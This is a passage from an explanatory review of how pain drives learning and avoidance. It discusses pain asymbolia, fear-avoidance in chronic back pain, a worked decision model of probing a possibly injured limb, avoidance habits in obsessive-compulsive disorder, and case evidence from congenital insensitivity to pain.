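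In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, all of whom had had strokes. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, these patients showed no withdrawal behaviour and "seemed incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors". If that is right, a person needs to mind pain, as well as detect it, to learn from it. Wiech and Tracey (2013) also say in *Pain, decisions, and actions* that people with asymbolia commonly have severe injuries, partly because they don't protect themselves after being hurt.

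The evidence for this is thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 published cases. Berthier and colleagues tested their patients soon after their strokes, when they had had little time to learn anything, and Anna H. died within three months of hers. Most of Schilder's eleven patients also had trouble with language and with planning movements, either of which could make someone react oddly to a pinprick. Anna H.'s trouble planning movements faded quite quickly while her indifference to pain remained, so the movement problem can't explain her behaviour.

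Many patients also ignored threats. Anna H. stayed calm when doctors gestured at her with a knife and a hammer, and Schilder considered calling the condition "danger asymbolia". Her stroke may therefore have removed her response to danger in general. If so, her injuries don't show what pain alone contributes to self-protection.

The location of the damage that causes asymbolia is also uncertain. The condition is usually attributed to a lesion in or near the insula that cuts the link between sensing pain and reacting to it emotionally. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who still found pain distressing after losing much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides. It adds that nobody has replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage.

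| Condition | Damage signal | Withdrawal reflex | Motivation to avoid pain | Earlier learning from pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity | Absent | Not triggered | Never develops | None |
| Sensation lost in a joint as an adult | Absent in that joint | Not triggered there | Intact elsewhere | Decades |
| Pain asymbolia | Present | Weak, never properly measured | Weak or absent | Decades |

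### Fear of moving

Pain sometimes lasts long after an injury should have healed. The fear-avoidance account, associated with the psychologists Johan Vlaeyen and Steven Linton, attributes part of this to a vicious circle. Someone with back pain takes it as a sign of serious damage, becomes afraid of bending and stops doing it. Inactivity makes the back weaker and the person more disabled, which seems to confirm the fear. Avoiding bending also prevents extinction of the fear, as pressing the button did in Lovibond and colleagues' experiment. A less frightened person starts moving again and recovers.

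Wiech and Tracey review evidence that patients who avoid movement more are more disabled, and that fear of movement strongly predicts patients' own ratings of their disability. But people with worse back problems have more reason to avoid bending, so disability could be causing the avoidance rather than resulting from it.

Experiments support parts of the circle. Meulders and colleagues gave healthy people a painful shock after one joystick movement but not after another. The participants came to fear the movement followed by the shock and were slower to start it. A movement can therefore become a warning cue, just as a lamp can. Barke and colleagues showed pictures of back-straining movements to people with chronic back pain and to healthy people. The patients rated the pictures as more unpleasant than the healthy people did, but brain scans showed no corresponding difference between the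 groups.

Neither experiment followed people from a new injury to chronic pain. The most useful evidence would come from randomly assigning recently injured people to a treatment that reduces their fear and checking whether fewer of them are disabled a year later.

### Is the limb still injured?

Avoidance can also outlast an injury in someone who reasons well and isn't especially afraid. *Homeostasis After Injury*, a chapter of Mahajan's thesis that he published with Peter Dayan and Ben Seymour in 2026, treats recovery as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent in such a process cannot observe the true state, here whether the body is still injured, so it estimates the probability of each state from what it senses and acts on that estimate.

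The model explains why people press and flex a sore limb even though it hurts. The pain has a price, but the result is informative. An invented example shows when the information is worth having. Using a healed limb for a day is worth 10, using an injured one is worth −20, and resting is worth 0. The agent can also probe the limb before deciding. Probing always gives the right answer, and costs 2 in pain if the limb is still injured and nothing if it has healed. If the agent thinks the limb is injured with probability $b$, the expected values are

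$$\text{use at once: } 10(1-b) - 20b \qquad \text{probe first: } 10(1-b) - 2b$$

| Probability of injury, $b$ | Use at once | Probe first | Rest | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 7.6 | 0 | Probe |
| 0.5 | −5 | 4 | 0 | Probe |
| 0.9 | −17 | −0.8 | 0 | Rest |

When the limb is as likely to be injured as not, the agent shouldn't risk using it, but it should accept some pain to find out more. Once $b$ is above about 0.83, the likely pain outweighs the chance of finding that the limb is healthy, so the agent rests, which gives it no new evidence. If it also assumes that the injury is permanent, it will still put the chance of injury at 0.9 long after the limb has healed.

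*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* calls this idea the "information restriction hypothesis". Protective behaviour keeps patients from getting evidence of recovery, so their belief in an injury persists and the pain may become chronic. Mahajan presents the model as a quantitative complement to the fear-avoidance account. The model can explain chronic pain by this lack of evidence alone, even if inactivity doesn't weaken the body.

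The trap in the example is quite easy to escape. If an agent thinks an injured limb has a 1% chance of healing each day, its $b$ will fall below 0.83 after eight days of rest, and it will probe again. An agent that expects to use the result for the next ten days will probe at any $b$ up to about 0.98. Greater sensitivity to pain makes the trap harder to escape. If the penalty for probing an injured limb is 8 instead of 2, the agent stops probing once $b$ is above about 0.56. This may matter for patients, since there is some evidence that people with chronic pain are more sensitive to punishment.

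The model shows that a sensible agent could get stuck, but not that patients get stuck for this reason. Researchers could test this by asking patients how likely they think it is that they are still injured, then having them try a movement under safe conditions. If patients avoid movement because they lack evidence, both their estimates and their avoidance should fall after painless trials. Real movements are also less reliable tests of injury than the probes in the example, because a healed back can hurt when it bends. A patient who takes that pain as proof of injury will become more convinced with each painful test.

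### When the patient knows the danger has gone

Better information should help people who avoid something because of a mistaken belief, including the healthy volunteers who kept avoiding a harmless triangle, but it may not help people who avoid out of habit. Wiech and Tracey make this distinction for chronic pain, and suggest that habitual avoidance might continue even after successful treatment of the pain that caused it.

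The best-known test of avoidance habits in patients concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues, 2014) compared 25 patients with 25 people without the disorder. Participants learned to respond to warning cues to prevent shocks. The researchers then made one of the shocks impossible, much as de Wit and colleagues later did with students.

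After brief training, both groups could hold back the response that no longer served a purpose. After long training, the patients made this needless response more often than the other group, even though they understood the task equally well and did not expect more shocks or sweat more at the cues than the others did. People who kept responding tended to report an urge to do so.

Unlike the agent with the healed limb, these patients had enough evidence, and they were no more afraid than anyone else in the experiment. Habit is therefore a good explanation, and Piccolo and colleagues tried to reproduce this pattern with their simulated prey. But the groups were small, and an unnecessary response had almost no downside, so some patients may have responded just in case. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce stronger habits in healthy people through long training, which also leaves some doubt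 about how much the training contributed. An experiment on people who already have the disorder can't show whether strong habits lead to compulsions or result from years of them.

### What case evidence can establish

Some people with congenital insensitivity to pain reach their forties, and women with the condition can have children normally, according to GeneReviews. These people are counterexamples to the claim that an agent can't survive without reflexes against injury. But they have the help of parents, doctors and X-rays, so they don't show that an agent could survive alone. Mice that lack the same sodium channel throughout the body die soon after birth. Cox and colleagues link these deaths to a failure to feed, though, so the lack of pain may not be what kills them.

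The patients' injuries are harder to use as evidence that learning is necessary, because a toddler who bites through her tongue lacks both the reflex that would stop the bite and the pain that would teach her not to repeat it. The shortage of older men is better evidence. Men and women with the condition lack the same reflexes, so if men die younger, their behaviour is a likely reason. But young men without the condition also take more risks than young women, and nobody seems to have compared that difference with the one among patients. The street performer is weak evidence. Cox and colleagues present him as someone who failed to learn caution, but performing regularly for an audience may have taught him to be reckless.

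Doctors are also more likely to hear about patients who get badly hurt. Someone who learns early to be careful may never be diagnosed, which would make the condition look more dangerous than it is. Deaths before diagnosis would make it look less dangerous. Even patients with mutations in the same gene can differ in their reflexes. The six children in Pakistan blinked normally when something touched the eye, but the British girl did not.

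Following affected children and their unaffected siblings from birth would avoid some of these problems. If burns and bites became rarer with age while joint damage increased, that would suggest instruction can replace pain for visible dangers but not for hidden wear. Comparing the same person with and without pain would give stronger evidence. GeneReviews mentions a suggestion that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, might temporarily let some patients feel pain. Researchers could then test whether someone learns to avoid a harmful stimulus faster with the drug than without it, though the drug might also make all of the patient's old injuries hurt at once.
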